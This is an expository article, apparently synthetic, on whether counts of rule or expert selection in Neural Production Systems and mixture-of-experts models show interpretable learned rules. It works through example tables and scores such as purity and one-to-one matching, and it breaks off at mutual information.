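# Rule selection statistics as evidence that a neural network has learned interpretable rules

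## What is a learned rule, and how does a network select one?

Rule selection statistics are counts of how often a neural network uses each of several internal components on different kinds of input. Most neural networks pass every input through all of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Others divide part of the work among components with their own parameters, and a selector picks one or a few of them for each input. A researcher can log the picks, sort the inputs into categories that people recognise, and check whether the selector picks different components for different categories. If one component handles nearly every addition and another nearly every subtraction, it is natural to say that the network has learned a rule for each.

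Researchers have reasoned this way about small networks trained on toy problems, where they call the components rules, and about large language models, where they call them experts. Much of the reasoning comes from an older kind of program, in which people wrote the rules by hand and could therefore read them.

### Rules that people wrote

The older program is the production system, which goes back to a 1943 proposal by the logician Emil Post. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide it into a set of rules, a store of symbols (often called working memory) that describes the current state, and an interpreter. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. The interpreter repeatedly looks for a rule whose condition matches the memory and carries out that rule's action, which changes the memory.

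One small example has two rules and a memory that holds up to five items. New items enter at the front and push old ones off the end. Any item that matches a condition moves to the front.

- Rule 1: if the memory contains DD and an expression that begins with EE, add BB.
- Rule 2: if the memory contains XX, add CC and then DD.

Suppose the memory holds XX, QQ, (EE FF), RR and SS. Rule 1 fails because there is no DD. Rule 2 matches, and the memory becomes DD, CC, XX, QQ, (EE FF). On the next cycle, Rule 1 matches because Rule 2 added DD, and Rule 2 matches again because XX is still there. The interpreter must choose between them. Here it takes the first match in the list, so Rule 1 acts and the memory becomes BB, DD, (EE FF), CC, XX. Other systems give priority to the most specific rule, or to the one that matches the most recent data.

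The rules in such a system don't call each other directly. Rule 2 affects Rule 1 only through what it leaves in memory, so a programmer can often delete one rule and the rest will still behave sensibly. People can also read the rules. For example, MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could often explain a conclusion by printing the rule behind it.

Even so, a system built from legible rules could be hard to follow. Davis and King found the step-by-step behaviour of production systems "rather opaque", because a reader has to keep the whole memory and rule set in mind at every cycle. They also describe a large system, built by Rychener in 1975, in which one piece of knowledge could take several rules and one rule could serve several pieces of knowledge. So rules did not always match human concepts neatly, even when people wrote them.

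### Rules that a network learns

*Neural Production Systems* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) keeps the basic structure of a production system but makes its parts learnable. The resulting system is designed mainly for networks that predict what the objects in an observed scene will do next.

A set of $M$ slots, $V_1, \dots, V_M$, serves as working memory. Each slot is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents one object. An encoder updates the slots from each new video frame and their previous contents. The slots are interchangeable, so it makes no difference whether the apple is represented in slot 1 or slot 2.

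The network has $N$ rules. Rule $i$ consists of a learned vector $\vec{R}_i$, which serves as its condition, and a small neural network $\mathrm{MLP}_i$, which serves as its action. Both start with arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them, together with the rest of the network, to reduce the error on the task.

To find a rule for a slot $V_p$, called the primary slot, the selector multiplies the slot by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_p = V_p W^q$, and multiplies each rule's vector by another matrix to get a key, $k_i = \vec{R}_i W^k$. The score of rule $i$ is the dot product $q_p k_i$, which is large when query and key point the same way. The selector then adds random noise to every score and takes the highest:

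$$r = \operatorname{argmax}_i \,(q_p k_i + \gamma_i), \qquad \gamma_i \sim \mathrm{Gumbel}(0,1).$$

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and picking the option with the highest total is equivalent to drawing an option at random with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores (the exponential of each score divided by the sum of all the exponentials). If three rules score 2, 1 and 0, the selector picks them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. So with the noise on, the same slot in the same state can receive different rules on different occasions, and a count of picks is a sample from these probabilities.

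Hard choices are awkward to train. Training works by computing how a slight change in each parameter would change the error, and a slight change in a score usually leaves the winner where it was. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, supplied the workaround that Didolkar and colleagues use. Alongside the hard choice the network computes a soft copy of it,

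$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of option $i$, $g_i$ is the noise and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the soft copy approaches 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else. In the "straight-through" version the network acts on the hard choice and, when the time comes to adjust the parameters, pretends that it acted on the soft one.

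The resulting gradient is only an approximation. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature makes the estimate less biased but noisier. Didolkar and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0. For a given draw of the noise, the temperature affects the gradient but not which rule is selected.

Once a rule has won, the selector picks a second slot, the contextual slot $V_c$, by the same method: a query from the primary slot, keys from all the slots, noise, and the highest score. The rule's small network then takes both slots as input, and the system adds its output to the primary slot:

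$$V_p \leftarrow V_p + \mathrm{MLP}_r([V_p, V_c]).$$

The paper describes rules as having conditions on a pair of slots, but in its formulas a rule's score depends only on the primary slot, and the rule is selected before the contextual slot is used. A rule for colliding balls can therefore be selected reliably only if the vector for one ball already contains some information about the collision. The score is also a linear function of the primary slot's vector. Without the noise, each rule is therefore selected within a flat-sided region of the space of possible slot contents, and its "condition" is that the vector lies in that region.

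Didolkar and colleagues describe a parallel and a sequential version of the system. In the parallel version, every slot gets a rule at every step. Since many objects don't need to change, the selector can also choose a null rule, which has a vector for matching but no action, so the slot stays the same. In the sequential version, the selector compares all $N \times M$ pairs of rule and slot and changes only the slot in the winning pair. It can repeat this for several stages within one time step.

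The difference affects how often a slot changes. If selection were uniformly random, a parallel system with two rules and a null rule would change a given slot two times in three, while a sequential system with three slots would change it one time in three per stage. The difference also affects counts, because an object at rest can appear as a long run of null picks in the parallel system's statistics but may hardly appear in the sequential system's.

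The paper claims that its rules have several advantages of classical rules, including that one can add, change or delete a rule independently of the others. It also grants that these properties concern how the network represents knowledge and leave open what knowledge it represents. The architecture gives each rule its own parameters but doesn't guarantee that each set of parameters will hold a single operation. The standard action network has a hidden layer of 128 units, which is enough for it to perform one operation on one sort of slot and a quite different operation on another.

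### Experts in large language models

The mixture-of-experts layer is a similar design used in large models. It saves computation by letting a model have far more parameters than it uses on any one input. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse form, with models of up to 137 billion parameters. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector $x$. A mixture-of-experts layer has $E$ parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them.

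Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard version. The selector, here called the router, multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix $\mathbf{W}_r$ to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights $g_i(x)$ that sum to one. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a set $\mathcal{T}$, and adds up their outputs in proportion:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

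Each row of $\mathbf{W}_r$ has the same role as the vector $\vec{R}_i$ in Neural Production Systems. In both cases, the score is linear in the input and nobody has written down the condition. But more than one expert usually processes each token. Two experts may process the same token with weights of 0.6 and 0.05, and a plain count records one selection for each.

The numbers are also much larger. Lasy and colleagues give 8 to 128 experts per layer as typical, and Kimi (2026) reports that its K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, activates 16 out of 896. Working out by hand what each of 896 experts does in every layer is impractical, so researchers working at this scale rely heavily on statistics.

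Left to itself, a router tends to settle on a few favourites. Shazeer and colleagues saw why: the experts that the router picks early get more training, become better, and so attract still more picks, while the others stay poor. Their remedy was an extra penalty during training. They added up each expert's weights over a batch of examples and penalised the network when these totals were unequal. (A second penalty evened out the number of examples per expert, which can differ even when the total weights agree.)

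A common later form, which *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, is

$$\mathcal{L} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is now the number of experts, $D_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average weight the router gives it. Take four experts and one pick per token. If the router spreads tokens and weights evenly, the penalty is 1; if it gives everything to one expert, the penalty is 4.

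Some recent models balance the load differently. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) studies a layer in which each expert has a bias, a number that the training procedure adjusts after every step according to how many tokens the expert has received. The layer uses the bias to select experts, but not to weight their outputs. K3 uses a variant named Quantile Balancing, which, according to *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), calculates the adjustments from the distribution of the router's scores. In all these schemes, an expert may receive a token partly because it had received too few tokens, a reason unrelated to the token's meaning.

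The same Muon paper describes a layer with a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses from. Because the router never selects the shared expert, rule counts omit it, however much it contributes to the layer's output.

### The selection table

A selection table has a row for each situation, meaning a category that a person uses to sort the inputs, and a column for each rule. Each cell holds the number of times the selector picked that rule in that situation. Here is an invented example with two rules and two situations, for a network that predicts the motion of blocks:

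| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving block | 900 | 100 |
| Resting block | 10 | 90 |

The rows of the table show that the selector picked Rule 1 for 90 per cent of moving blocks and Rule 2 for 90 per cent of resting blocks. But calling Rule 2 the rule for resting blocks would be misleading, because the block was moving in 100 of the 190 cases where the selector picked it. This happens because there are many more moving blocks than resting ones.

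Published tables differ in which of these readings they allow. Didolkar and colleagues report raw counts for one task, so a reader can compute both. For another task, they report only the probability of each rule given the object, which is the row reading.

The finished table does not show some of the choices involved in making it. A person, rather than the network, chooses the situations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token adds $k$ counts at every mixture-of-experts layer, and the analyst may or may not weight them. The table also records only which component the selector picked, not what that component then did to the slot or token.

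### Three things "intuitive" can mean

Didolkar and colleagues call several findings "intuitive". They write of an "intuitive factorization of rules and entities", of a network that learns "intuitive rules" from data, and of a selection pattern for stacked blocks that is "quite intuitive" given how the blocks move. The word covers at least three distinct claims.

Calling a network's learned rules interpretable can mean that each piece of knowledge sits in its own component, so that an engineer could alter one without disturbing the others. It can mean that the rules can be named, in the sense that a person can briefly say when each one is used. Or it can mean that each rule performs the operation it is named for, so that the component labelled "subtraction" subtracts.

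Handwritten rules usually have all three properties, because the programmer who chose the name also wrote the condition and the action. Learned rules can have one without the others. Two components might be perfectly separate but divide the inputs in a way that makes no sense to anyone. A component might be selected for every subtraction and nothing else, which makes it easy to name, but have no effect because it adds a vector of zeros each time.

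Getting from a selection table to the strongest of these claims takes an argument with several premises:

1. Selection follows a human category. The picks line up with situations that people recognise.
2. Neither the design of the system nor chance explains the match.
3. The name covers what the rule is selected for, including the cases outside the situations that the analyst thought to count.
4. The rule carries out the operation in its name.
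5. The division of labour is not an accident of one training run.

A table of counts is direct evidence of how well the network's picks match the categories. The other premises need separate support, because each could be false without changing the table.

The network's design can produce a match in several ways. If the network receives the name of the operation as part of its input, the selector may simply pass that name along. Because routers are linear, they also tend to send inputs with similar vectors to the same experts, regardless of what those experts have learned. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly argues that routing reflects geometry, and not necessarily expertise in a domain.

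A name can also be accurate but leave out most of what a rule does. Lasy and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that an expert specialises in a coherent domain, such as medical text, from the one they favour, that it specialises in a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. An analyst who sorts inputs by topic could find that the network often selects an expert for medical text and name it accordingly, without testing for the other features that cause the network to select it.

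A network can select the correct expert for every input even when its experts do nothing. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves this by constructing a model in which a shared path performs the correct operation on every input and every expert contributes exactly zero. The router still outputs the correct label each time, so the selection table is flawless. A second model has nothing in the shared path and puts each operation in its own expert. The two models produce identical outputs and identical selection tables. They differ only under forced selection, an experiment that makes the network apply an expert other than the one it chose. The second model's output then changes to match the substituted expert, while the first model's output stays the same. The construction is artificial and does not show that trained models look like the first one, but it does mean that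 evidence about what a rule does has to come from something other than the selection table.

Some variation between training runs is harmless. Rule numbers are arbitrary, so a second run from a different random start could assign subtraction to Rule 3 instead of Rule 1 without changing anything important. But the second run could also divide the operations among the rules differently, for example by which coordinate changes instead of by whether the operation adds or subtracts. The two runs would then have learned different rules, even though somebody might call each run's table intuitive.

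## What did the first selection tables show?

The early selection tables come from small networks trained on toy problems. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the true operations and could check the network's selections against them. In some experiments, the network had to infer the operation from the data, while in others the input named it. A clean match between selections and operations is much stronger evidence of learned rules in the first case.

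### Experts that repair images

In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) altered images of handwritten digits in ten ways: shifts of four pixels in eight directions, inverted contrast, and added noise. They then trained ten small networks, called experts, to turn altered digits back into normal ones. The training data had no labels for the alterations and never paired an altered image with its original.

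Every expert processes every image. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell real digits from the experts' outputs and gives each output a score. The system selects the expert whose output scores highest, and only that expert trains on the image. An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise therefore trains on more noisy digits and improves further.

At the start of training, the system spread each kind of altered image almost evenly over the experts. By the end of a successful run, it nearly always selected a different expert for each alteration. Seven of the ten runs succeeded. In the other three, one expert handled two alterations and another handled none.

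Parascandolo and colleagues also tried using more and fewer experts than the ten alterations. With 16 experts, the system never selected six of them. With only six, some experts had to handle more than one alteration, and the grouping made some sense, since one expert took the shifts to the left, lower left and upper left. But six experts repaired the digits less well than ten. An ordinary digit classifier, which scored about 99 per cent on unaltered digits and 40 per cent on altered ones, scored at most 72 per cent on the output of the six experts. With ten experts, it came close to its score on unaltered digits.

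Because the discriminator scores each expert's output, an expert can't keep winning noisy images unless its outputs look like clean digits. The selection counts therefore carry some information about what the experts do, but they don't rule out errors in which an expert turns a noisy 4 into a clean 9, which could in principle also get a high score. The classifier results make it unlikely that this happened often. The team also ran every expert on every kind of altered image, using letters from alphabets absent from training, and found that each expert applied the same transformation whatever the input.

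The clean split depended on how training began. The experimenters first trained every expert to copy its input, so that the experts all started from similar positions. Without this step, only one run in ten gave arguably good results. In the bad runs, one expert could win images from many tasks early on, which made it hard for the others to catch up.

### Rules for moving objects

Three years later, *Object Files and Schemata* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) introduced the direct predecessor of Neural Production Systems. This network stores each object in a slot and updates the slot with one of several sets of parameters, called schemata, which correspond to rules.

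The selector tries every rule on the slot before choosing one. It derives each rule's key from the state the rule would produce and compares that key with a query from the slot's current state, so a rule's score depends on its effect. Neural Production Systems dropped this step, so it needs to run only the rule it has picked, but its scores no longer depend directly on what the rules do. If an engineer swapped the actions of two rules in a trained Neural Production System, each rule would still get the same score for the same slot.

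Goyal and colleagues first tested a network with three rules on a single ball that accelerated, moved at constant velocity or took a random walk. After about five frames, the network settled on a different rule for each type of motion. In a second experiment, the ball could switch between horizontal and vertical motion, and the network again learned one rule for each. Markers in the image indicated the current motion, so the network had to learn to use them but didn't have to infer the type of motion from the ball's path.

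The evidence is thinner for the harder tasks. In one, an agent searched a maze of rooms for an object such as a key, using four rules. The paper calls the pattern of picks interpretable, gives the example of the network using rule 4 when the key is in view, and supports this with a picture of the picks along one trajectory. This suggests a hypothesis, but a reader would also want to know how often the selector picks rule 4 when no key is in view, and what the other three rules are for. In rooms larger than those it had trained in, the agent succeeded in 82 per cent of trials, against 56 per cent for a standard recurrent network and 74 per cent for a bigger one. These figures suggest that the design is useful, but they don't help establish what rule 4 means.

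For scenes with several bouncing balls, the team expected separate rules for collisions, straight-line motion, contact with walls and movement behind an obstacle. They report that the network, given ten rules, used three in scenes where a curtain hid part of the view and four in scenes with six to eight balls. These counts are close to what they expected, but they don't show which events each rule handled.

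### Four operations on digits

Didolkar and colleagues returned to handwritten digits for the first test of Neural Production Systems. (The latest version of the paper, from March 2022, is titled *Neural Production Systems: Learning Rule-Governed Visual Dynamics*.) The network had four rules and four transformations to perform, and it used a different rule for each. Rule 1 handled all 5,039 downward shifts, Rule 2 all 4,950 upward shifts, Rule 3 all 5,030 rotations to the right, and Rule 4 all 4,981 rotations to the left.

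There are no exceptions in 20,000 cases. If the selection noise was on during the count, the top rule must have outscored the others by a wide margin. A rule that scores 10 below the top rule is still selected about once for every 22,000 times the top rule is, so three such rules should produce two or three exceptions in 20,000 cases.

But this network's input included the operation to perform, encoded as a "one-hot" vector (a list of four numbers in which a single 1 marks the operation). So the network didn't have to discover that the data contained four operations, or recognise which one applied.

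How informative it is that the network kept the operations apart depends on whether the action network could read this vector. Normally, the action network reads the same slot as the selector. If it could read the vector here too, a single rule could have learned all four transformations, so it is informative that training spread them across different rules. If only the selector could read the vector, the task required separate rules, because two operations that shared a rule would turn the same image into the same output, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

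On either reading, the counts show that each operation ended up in its own component, but not that the network discovered the operations itself. The older experiment with ten experts is better evidence of discovery, although its table was less perfect, because nothing in its input identified the alteration.

### Arithmetic on coordinates

The second toy task removed the label. The network received two points, and the correct answer came from changing one coordinate of one point with the help of the other point. For example, if the first point is (3, 5) and the second is (2, 4), there are four possible results:

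- X addition gives (5, 5).
- X subtraction gives (1, 5).
- Y addition gives (3, 9).
- Y subtraction gives (3, 1).

The selector had to choose which point to change, which point to use as context, and which of four rules to apply. To make this possible, Didolkar and colleagues gave it the correct result along with the two points. The action network, which had to compute the answer, didn't receive the result, so it couldn't copy it. The selector therefore had to identify the operation from a worked example. This is easier than predicting what will happen next, but it is a form of discovery, because the network was given no description of the four operations.

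As training went on, the network came to use a different rule for each operation. Part of the explanation is that the task punishes mixing. Suppose that one rule handles both X addition and X subtraction. Its action network sees the same two points in both cases and has to give the same answer, although the right answer is sometimes $X_0 + X_1$ and sometimes $X_0 - X_1$. If a fraction $p$ of the cases are additions, the smallest average squared error it can achieve is

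$$4p(1-p)X_1^2.$$

The error is $X_1^2$ for an even mix and still $0.36X_1^2$ for a mix of nine to one. It falls to zero only when the rule handles a single operation.

However, this argument applies to each pair of points separately, so the network could also get low error by assigning the operations to rules differently for different inputs. For example, Rule 1 could add when the first coordinate is large and subtract when it is small, while Rule 2 does the opposite. Every answer would be right, but the selection table would show both rules being used for each operation. A table that matches each operation to one rule therefore means that the network assigned them the same way across the whole range of inputs, which accuracy alone doesn't require. This seems to be the paper's best evidence that a network can find, without labels, the division a person would have chosen.

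The comparison with a baseline strengthens the case. The baseline replaced the matching of queries and keys with a separate routing network, and had four times as many parameters in total. It could in principle have found the same division, but it didn't separate the operations properly. Its mean squared error was 0.04, against 0.01 for Neural Production Systems. So not every selector produces a clean table on this task. The test is reasonable because the authors knew the true operations, said in advance what a good result would look like, and showed that a plausible alternative didn't achieve it. However, it compares their selector with only one other design.

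Having four rules for four operations still gave the network a hint about how many operations to find. The paper addresses this with a further run in which the network had five rules:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X addition | 360 | 99 | 45 | 13 | 0 | 517 |
| X subtraction | 0 | 482 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 483 |
| Y subtraction | 0 | 39 | 453 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
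| Y addition | 0 | 57 | 15 | 99 | 335 | 506 |

Didolkar and colleagues expected the network to use only four of the rules. They read the table as confirming this and concluded that the network "successfully recovers all possible operations" in the data. The claim about usage is fair, because Rule 4 accounts for only 115 of the 2,000 picks. Each of the other four rules is also the most common choice for a different operation.

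The separation is looser than in the digit task, though. The selector picked Rule 2 for all but one of the X subtractions, but it also picked Rule 2 for 195 other cases, so X subtractions make up only 71 per cent of the cases where it was picked. About a third of the Y additions went to rules other than Rule 5. Some of these stray picks may be harmless, because adding and subtracting the second point's coordinate give nearly the same result when it is close to zero. The table doesn't show whether the stray picks were of this kind, because it groups cases by operation and not by the size of the numbers.

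### Stacked blocks and the null rule

The phrase "rule selection statistics" comes from a figure about a more realistic task. The data show three objects stacked on top of each other. The network sees the first frame and predicts each object's bounding box, the rectangle around it, in the frames that follow. The figure gives the probability that the network picks each rule for each object:

| | "Rule 1" | "Rule 2" |
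|---|---|---|
| Top block | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Middle block | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Bottom block | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The caption calls it intuitive that the bottom block mostly triggers rule 2, since that block stays still in most examples while the upper ones fall. It adds that rule 2 captures information about static objects and rule 1 captures the physics of how the upper objects move and interact.

In the main text, however, Didolkar and colleagues explain that "Rule 2" is the null rule and "Rule 1" stands for all the other rules together. This undercuts the caption, because the null rule has no action network and so can't contain any knowledge of how static objects behave. It has learned only a vector that helps determine when the network leaves a slot alone.

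The other column doesn't show what each ordinary rule was doing. The best parallel model for this task had two ordinary rules plus the null rule. The figure for the top block would be 84 per cent whether one rule accounted for all of it or the two shared it equally. It would also be the same whether one rule dealt with falling and the other with sliding, or the two were nearly identical.

The figure shows how often the network updates each block. The order is sensible, because the network most often switches off updating for the block that moves least. But if the figure comes from the model with two ordinary rules, the middle block's update rate of 62 per cent is close to the two in three that random selection would give, so most of the evidence comes from the top and bottom blocks.

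Another problem is that the table sorts the picks by position in the stack, while the explanation is about motion. Position and motion are correlated in these data because the bottom block usually rests while the others fall. A network that skips updates for whatever is at rest would produce roughly this table, and so would one that skips updates for whatever is lowest in the picture, moving or not.

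To tell these apart, one would sort the same picks by position and motion at once. The two explanations then make different predictions:

| | If picks follow motion | If picks follow position |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom block at rest | mostly null | mostly null |
| Bottom block moving | mostly updated | mostly null |
| Upper block at rest | mostly null | mostly updated |
| Upper block moving | mostly updated | mostly updated |

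Only the two middle rows matter, and those cases are rare in this dataset. It may already contain some, in frames where a stack hasn't started to fall or where a falling block has knocked the bottom one sideways. If there are too few, a simulator can generate more, such as stacks that stay up and stacks whose bottom block slides away. It would also help to know which frames produced the 29 per cent of picks that did update the bottom block. If those picks cluster in frames where that block moved, motion is the better explanation.

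This test would clarify what the null rule responds to. One would have to give each of the two ordinary rules its own column before learning anything about them.

### When accuracy says little about the rules

The results of Didolkar and colleagues give little support for filling such gaps by assuming that if the network predicts the physics well, its rules capture the physics.

On the stacked blocks, their parallel model had an error of 1.250 over 15 frames, about the same as the 1.254 of an earlier method that lets every object influence every other. Over 30 frames, twice the length it had trained on, its error was 15 per cent lower (5.41 against 6.38). The authors credit the model's design, which lets each block take account of only one other block at a time. This explanation doesn't require the rules to have distinct meanings.

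For bouncing balls, the paper's opening diagram shows one rule for collisions between balls and another for collisions with a wall. The diagram illustrates the purpose of the design, not a trained network's selections. The paper illustrates those selections for one episode, in which two different rules act on balls, but it doesn't say how the rules differ. A table of selections for ball collisions, wall collisions and free movement would show whether the network had learned the division in the diagram, and a simulator could easily label these events.

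The ball model predicted well. Its score measures how closely its grouping of pixels into balls matched the true grouping, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The sequential version, with ten rules, scored 0.85 on scenes with four balls, against 0.84 for an improved version of the 2020 system. With six to eight balls, it scored 0.36 against 0.26. These scores are averages over only two training runs. They suggest that the design handles extra objects better, but a network could get the same scores with ten rules that divide the work in a way no one could describe.

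The clearest example is a simulated world in which heavier blocks push lighter ones out of their way. The authors compared Neural Production Systems with a graph neural network, which updates every object at every step by considering all pairs. The graph network uses one set of parameters for all pairs, so they gave their own system only one rule to make the comparison fair. Their system still predicted better at one, five and ten steps ahead.

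A selection table for a single rule has one column, so it can't show any division of labour. The advantage must have come from something other than specialised rules, and the paper attributes it to the way the system picks one object to change and one other object to consider. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that a network's rules mean different things.

In the coordinate task, the choice of rule was the action network's only information about which operation to perform, so mixing the rules lowered accuracy. In the block world, by contrast, a single action network receives the two objects involved as input, and these are enough to determine what should happen. Accuracy is informative about the rules only when the network can't do the task without keeping them distinct.

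### From objects to instructions

Pilault, Liu and colleagues later used the same design to steer a language model whose own parameters stay fixed, in *On Conditional and Compositional Language Model Differentiable Prompting* (2023). Their system reads a short text, such as an instruction to translate from French to English or the topic of a news article, and turns it into a series of vectors that it inserts ahead of the language model's internal states. Its rules are attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text, and the selector picks several of them for each short text.

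The paper compares its system with a similar one that has no rule selection. Both had to convert simple commands such as "walk right twice" into sequences of actions. When the training data contained "jump" only on its own and the test combined it with other words, the system with rule selection got 99.2 per cent right and the one without got 90.9. On commands longer than any in training, both mostly failed, getting 11.4 and 9.3 per cent right. Selecting rules helped, at least on the first kind of test. As in the block world, this is evidence about the value of the architecture, but it doesn't identify what any rule does.

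Two features of the system make it harder to infer what each rule does from selection counts. First, the conditioning text in many of its tasks states the task explicitly, as the one-hot vector did for the digits, so a match between rules and tasks would again not show that the network had discovered the distinction itself. Second, Pilault and colleagues found that selecting half of the available rules for each condition typically works best. With eight rules, that allows 70 different sets of four, so a task could have its own distinctive set even if no rule in it had an identifiable function.

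## How is the match between rules and situations measured?

The digit table had no exceptions, so it needs no score. The arithmetic table for the network with five rules is harder to describe. A reader could see four learned operations with a little noise, or a network that sent about a third of the cases of two operations to the wrong rules. Several standard scores reduce such a table to one number, where 1 is a perfect match. For this table, they range from 0.62 to 0.89.

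Here are the counts again, this time with column totals:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X addition | 360 | 99 | 45 | 13 | 0 | 517 |
| X subtraction | 0 | 482 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 483 |
| Y subtraction | 0 | 39 | 453 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Y addition | 0 | 57 | 15 | 99 | 335 | 506 |
| Total | 360 | 677 | 513 | 115 | 335 | 2,000 |

### Reading across and reading down

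Let $n_{sr}$ be the number of times the selector picked rule $r$ in situation $s$, $a_s$ the total for that row, $b_r$ the total for that column, and $N$ the total for the table. The row reading of a cell (how likely the rule is in that situation) and the column reading (how likely the situation is for that rule) are

$$P(r \mid s) = \frac{n_{sr}}{a_s}, \qquad P(s \mid r) = \frac{n_{sr}}{b_r}.$$

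In the arithmetic table, every time the network selected Rule 5, the operation was a Y addition, but it selected Rule 5 for only 66 per cent of Y additions.

Rule 4 looks like a second, less frequently used rule for Y addition, although Didolkar and colleagues treated it as largely unused. The network selected it for 99 of the 506 Y additions, or about a fifth, and these made up 86 per cent of all Rule 4 selections.

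A large share of a row can also mislead, because the network uses some rules often in every situation. *MoEXViz* (2026), a tool for displaying how mixture-of-experts models route text, therefore has two measures. One ranks experts by how often a domain uses them. The other is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that rate to the expert's average rate over six domains. In the arithmetic table, the network used Rule 2 for 11 per cent of Y additions, about a third of the rule's average rate of 35 per cent over the four operations (a score of −1.6). Rule 4's 20 per cent is 3.4 times its average rate (a score of +1.8).

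In ordinary text the problem is worse, because common words such as "the" and "of" dominate almost any sample of tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) therefore compares the mix of tokens that each expert receives with the average mix for its layer. The score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they share no tokens.

Other scores combine the two directions. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) divides a domain's tokens into domain-specific and common ones, and gives expert $e$ the score

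$$g(e) = P(e \mid \text{domain})\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big].$$

Suppose the router picks one expert for 30 per cent of the domain's tokens, and 60 per cent of the tokens that expert receives are domain-specific. Its score is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06. If the router picks another expert for only 10 per cent of the domain's tokens, but 90 per cent of the tokens it receives are domain-specific, that expert scores 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08 and ranks higher.

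### Purity and one-to-one matching

The purity of a rule is the share of its picks that come from its most frequent situation. There are two ways to average it over $R$ rules:

$$\text{weighted purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r \max_s n_{sr}, \qquad \text{unweighted purity} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \frac{\max_s n_{sr}}{b_r}.$$

For the arithmetic table, the weighted version is (360 + 482 + 453 + 99 + 335) / 2,000, or 86.5 per cent. The unweighted version is the average of 100, 71.2, 88.3, 86.1 and 100, or 89.1 per cent. The unweighted version is higher because Rule 2, the most often selected and least pure rule, gets a weight of a fifth instead of a third.

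One-to-one matching is stricter because it pairs each situation with a different rule. It uses the pairing that covers the most picks and counts all other picks as errors. The best pairing here pairs X addition with Rule 1, X subtraction with Rule 2, Y subtraction with Rule 3 and Y addition with Rule 5, and covers 1,630 of the 2,000 picks, or 81.5 per cent.

Weighted purity gives 1,729 correct picks and matching gives 1,630. The difference is the 99 Y additions that went to Rule 4. Merging Rules 4 and 5 would raise matching to 86.5 per cent and leave weighted purity unchanged. The choice between the scores therefore depends on whether having two rules for one operation is a fault. It is a fault for someone who wants to change how the network does Y addition by editing a single component, but not for someone who wants to infer the operation from the rule.

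High purity is easy to get by having many groups, a well-known weakness that Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* describes for groups of documents. Splitting a rule in two never lowers weighted purity, which is always 1 when each example has its own rule. Purity is therefore hard to compare between a network with four rules and one with 896 experts.

Rare rules also look pure by accident. Suppose that four situations are equally common and a rule's picks have nothing to do with them. With one pick, the rule's purity is 100 per cent. With two picks it averages 62.5 per cent, and with three 56 per cent, although it would settle near 25 per cent if the selector used the rule often enough. The unweighted average gives such a rule as much say as one with a million picks. (For a rule with no picks, purity is zero divided by zero, and the analyst has to decide what to do with it.)

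Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, use unweighted purity but report it together with expert utilisation,

$$\sum_i \min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{E}\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $E$ is the number of experts. Utilisation is 1 if the load is perfectly even and $1/E$ if one expert gets everything. This is a sensible companion to purity, because it exposes a model in which many experts are pure only because they are nearly idle. It can't replace a look at the table, though. The arithmetic network has a utilisation of 0.805, while a network that used four of its five rules equally and never touched the fifth would score 0.800.

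A different problem arises when some situations are more common than others. In the invented example of moving and resting blocks, the selector picked Rule 1 for 900 of 1,000 moving blocks and Rule 2 for 90 of 100 resting blocks. Its weighted purity is 90.9 per cent. A collapsed selector, which picks Rule 1 every time, would also score 90.9 per cent, because that is the share of blocks that move. Across the rows, the collapsed selector even looks perfectly consistent, because it picks the same rule for every moving block and the same rule for every resting block.

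Finally, an average can hide a rule that several situations share. If ten rules are used equally often, nine are perfectly pure and the tenth is picked equally often for two operations, average purity is 95 per cent. It is also 95 per cent if 5 per cent of each rule's picks are stray. In the first case, one of the ten names is wrong, so a claim about a particular rule needs that rule's own figures.

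### Mutual information and the adjusted Rand index

Mutual information measures how much the rule reveals about the situation:

$$I = \sum_{s,r} \frac{n_{sr}}{N} \log_2 \frac{N\, n_{sr}}{a_s b_r}.$$

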